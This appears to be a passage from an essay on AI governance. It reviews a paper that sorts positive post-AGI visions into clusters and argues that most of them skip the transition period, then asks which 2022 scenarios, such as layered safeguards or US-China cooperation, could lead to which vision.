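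*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* (2026) finds this gap throughout the literature. It sorts the visions into overlapping clusters. In one, abundance and easy negotiation between AI agents make cooperation more attractive than conflict. In another, people with different values live as they like and can leave any community that tries to trap them. In a third, humanity keeps all its options open until it understands its values better. Others rely on a bargain between humanity and its AI successors, or on AI that works out what people would want after reflection.

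The author concludes that most of these visions lack a theory of transition. They describe the end and skip the dangerous period before it, when AI is advancing, the institutions for cooperation are unfinished and power is still contested. In the abundance cluster, for example, fighting over a slightly larger share may be pointless once everyone is rich, but a government that sees abundance coming has a reason to grab as much as it can beforehand, in what the author calls a "last scramble". The right to leave has a similar problem, since somebody has to enforce it against people or AI systems much stronger than the person leaving.

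The 2022 scenarios are almost entirely about the dangerous period and leave open Karnofsky's questions about the world after alignment.

Not every 2022 scenario can serve as a route to every later vision. The Apollo project, for example, depends on somebody getting far ahead, while the abundance cluster assumes that nobody gains a decisive advantage before the tools for cooperation are ready. Layered safeguards fits the abundance cluster better because it leaves several companies and governments with power.

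US-China cooperation fits best with keeping options open. The restrictions would give people time to think about their values as well as to solve alignment, but in the scenario they last only until alignment is solved. To keep options open after that, the governments would have to maintain some of the restrictions even though the original reason for them had gone and each government had a powerful aligned system it wanted to use.
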